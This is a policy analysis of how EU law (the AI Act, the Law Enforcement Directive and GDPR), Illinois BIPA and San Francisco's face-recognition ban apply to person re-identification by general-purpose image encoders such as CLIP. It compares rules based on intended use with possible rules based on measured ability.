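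None of the high-risk rules apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moved their start for biometric systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards providers are meant to follow. Some police systems may have longer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives 2 August 2030 as the compliance deadline for older systems intended for public authorities.

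### Are clothes and build biometric data?

The bans and the high-risk class both depend on the term "biometric", which may not cover much of what re-ID software does. Nguyen and colleagues examine the term in the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police. Video of recognisable people is personal data, so the directive applies to any search through it. Biometric data have stronger protection, and police may process them to uniquely identify somebody only where strictly necessary.

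Under the directive's definition, biometric data must come from specific technical processing, relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Instance search seems to meet the first condition, since it turns a suspect's photograph into a template and compares it with footage, as a face recogniser does. Nguyen and colleagues think it probably fails the other two, because in low-resolution footage a model relies on a mixture of clothes, accessories, hair colour and body shape, which can change and are shared by many people. They add that if such mixtures counted, any AI search for a person's appearance would be biometric identification, and the distinction between biometric and other personal data would blur.

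Their argument is plausible for blurry footage but much weaker for sharp pictures, in which general models can match strangers' faces. They also accept that it is often unclear which features a model used for a given match. When it is unclear, a police force can't show that the model didn't use the face.

For the AI Act, Nguyen and colleagues cite the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had the same requirement of unique identification, but the adopted law dropped it. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines biometric data as personal data, such as facial images and fingerprint data, produced by technical processing of a person's bodily or behavioural characteristics. According to the Commission's draft, the Act left out unique identification because it also covers systems that sort people into categories or infer their emotions. However, *Recital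 14* of the Act ties the term to the older definitions in data protection law, so a court could still interpret the Act as requiring unique identification.

Under the adopted wording, somebody's build or walk could be biometric data even if thousands of people share it, but a red coat couldn't be, because it isn't a characteristic of the wearer's body or behaviour. The European Commission draws roughly this line. Its draft includes software that identifies suspects by a combination of face, height, frame, hair and eye colour, and gait. The Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of examples, excludes software that follows a fleeing suspect across cameras by "clothing colour and body outline", provided it doesn't extract or match biometric features. Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that some re-ID escapes the strictest rules therefore holds on the Commission's reading of the final Act, although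 part of their reasoning doesn't apply.

This line works for software that has separate components for clothing and gait. A single CLIP embedding may reflect a woman's coat, build and face together, and only further searches with one of them hidden or changed would show which produced the match. The search's legal status then depends on the kind of test a rule on ability would require, but the definitions don't oblige anyone to run it.

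### General-purpose models

A provider's description of its system largely determines whether the high-risk rules apply. The Act defines a system's intended purpose through the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider of a general chat model might therefore avoid the rules simply by saying that the model isn't meant for identifying people.

The European Commission's draft treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it. A customer who turns a general system into a high-risk one may also take on the provider's duties.

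So ability already matters under this rule on use. A provider whose model matches strangers well will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen such searches. But a provider that never tests its model can more easily claim ignorance. The Act's duty to assess foreseeable misuse is part of risk management for high-risk systems, so it doesn't help to decide whether a system is high-risk. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

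The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models do depend on ability. They apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Re-ID fits this definition badly because a much less advanced model already poses the risk. CLIP, a free encoder from 2021, can match many strangers' faces.

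### Anonymous models and the right to erasure

Data protection law applies alongside the AI Act, and it raises the question of whether a model itself contains personal data. Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in its training set, either from its parameters or through its answers. The same test applies even if the developer never designed the model to produce such information, as Nguyen and colleagues note.

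This test treats naming people differently from matching them. A chat model that names an actor from a photograph reveals personal data learned in training, so it is unlikely to count as anonymous. A network trained only on pictures of objects could easily pass the test and still match strangers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the operator who loads footage of people then takes on data protection duties. The opinion therefore can't serve as a test for re-ID, and advertising a model as "anonymous" doesn't show that it can't match people.

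Under the right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in some circumstances require an organisation to delete their personal data. This could cover their photographs in a training set, the name a model has learned to associate with their face, or their embeddings in a search index. It doesn't cover a model's ability to match two new photographs of them, because that ability isn't data about anybody.

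A system that can't re-identify people may have trouble deleting their embeddings on request. If an index contains no names, a woman who wants her embeddings removed may have to supply a photograph so that the operator can search for her.

### Illinois and San Francisco

American rules on biometrics also mostly target use, but they vary by state and city. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of somebody's face geometry. People can sue a company directly for breaking the law, for $1,000 if it was negligent or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly.

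The law excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour, so it probably doesn't cover matching people by clothes and build. A court could reasonably decide either way on an embedding of a whole photograph, because CLIP has no separate step that measures a face, but its embeddings contain enough information to match faces. The law doesn't cover police searches at all, because it exempts local government and contractors working for it.

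In 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition, and several other cities adopted similar bans. The San Francisco ban covers software that identifies or verifies people from their faces. It doesn't cover a search by clothing and build, like the one Veritone sells, though that still needs the approval the city requires for surveillance technology in general.

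### One search tool under both approaches

The instance-search software that Nguyen and colleagues tested shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose a company sells it to police as a tool for finding bags and vehicles, and all its documents describe only that purpose. The table shows how the Commission's draft would probably treat five searches once the high-risk rules apply.

| What the officer searches with | Footage | Likely treatment |
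|---|---|---|
| A picture of the suspect's bag | Any | Outside the biometric rules |
| A picture of the suspect | Recordings directly linked to the crime scene, to work out what happened | Not high-risk, even if the software compares faces |
| A picture of the suspect | Recordings from stations along the escape route | High-risk and needs authorisation if the match uses biometric features |
| A picture of the suspect | Live street cameras | Banned, with exceptions, if the match uses biometric features |
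| A picture of a missing child | Recordings from stations | High-risk if the match uses biometric features, but needs no authorisation |

The software does the same calculation in each search. The rule on use separates the searches by purpose and footage, which a test of the model could never do. But the rule can treat similar searches very differently. The first search may lead the officer to the bag's owner as surely as the third, without any authorisation. The second and third are also hard to separate, because an officer working out what happened at a crime scene will often see which way the suspect went.

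A rule on ability would apply before the company sold anything. Suppose it allowed a release only if the model's mAP for people was below 10 on every test set. The untreated model would fail by a wide margin. With the confusion loss alone it would narrowly fail, at 10.6 on YouTube-VIS, and adding index exclusion would let it pass, at 1.7. Unlike the rule on use, this rule would give the company a strong reason to add both safeguards. However, the operator could switch off the index exclusion after the sale.

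### The missing threshold

The limit of 10 in this example is arbitrary. Nguyen and colleagues ask how accurate an unintended re-ID ability must be before a general tool effectively becomes a high-risk identification system, but they don't propose an answer.

A rule that set a numerical limit would also have to specify the test pictures, how to crop them, and whether the tester may train a classifier on the embeddings. With a limit of 10 on Market-1501, CLIP as released would fail by Nguyen and colleagues' score and pass by Balasubramanian's, which is far lower. If the law required a true match rate for faces below 50% at a 0.01% false match rate, one version of CLIP would fail on LFW and pass on the WebFace42M sample. The rule would also have to cover searches with part of a person. With a limit of 5, the model treated with the confusion loss would pass on whole people in CUHK03 but fail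 on central crops.

A strict limit could also keep useful encoders off the market while doing nothing about the copies of CLIP that people already have.

A weaker rule on ability would require providers to run a standard set of tests and publish the results, whatever they were. The standard would still have to specify the pictures and methods, but regulators wouldn't have to agree on a pass mark first. A police force buying an object-search tool would know beforehand that the tool also finds people, and the provider could no longer claim that such searches were unforeseeable.

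### Who would notice a forbidden search?

Rules on use work only if somebody finds out about the use. When an officer uses someone's picture to search old footage, that person normally never learns of it, so they can't complain. The Act requires high-risk identification systems to log each use, including the database searched and the pictures that led to a match. It doesn't require this of a tool sold for finding bags, and even a complete log might show only that an officer searched for a rucksack. The searches that break the tool's stated purpose may therefore leave the least evidence.

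Rules on use are even harder to apply to private individuals. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body using a system, but excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a stalker who asks a chat model to compare two photographs has none of a deployer's duties. The Commission's draft also doesn't count working out where a photograph was taken from its background as biometric identification. Laws against stalking still apply, but they usually depend on the victim noticing. The company that runs a chat service can watch for such requests, but nobody can monitor a model running on the stalker's own computer.

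The EU could close the gap for clothing without a rule on ability. The Commission can, under certain conditions, add uses to the high-risk list. It could add police searches that use a picture of a person to find more pictures of the same person, whatever features the software relies on. Nobody would have to work out whether an encoder had matched a face or a coat, and clothes wouldn't have to count as biometric data, as Nguyen and colleagues worried they would under a broader definition. The duty to keep logs would also cover these searches. The rule would still not cover a search for a suspect's rucksack.
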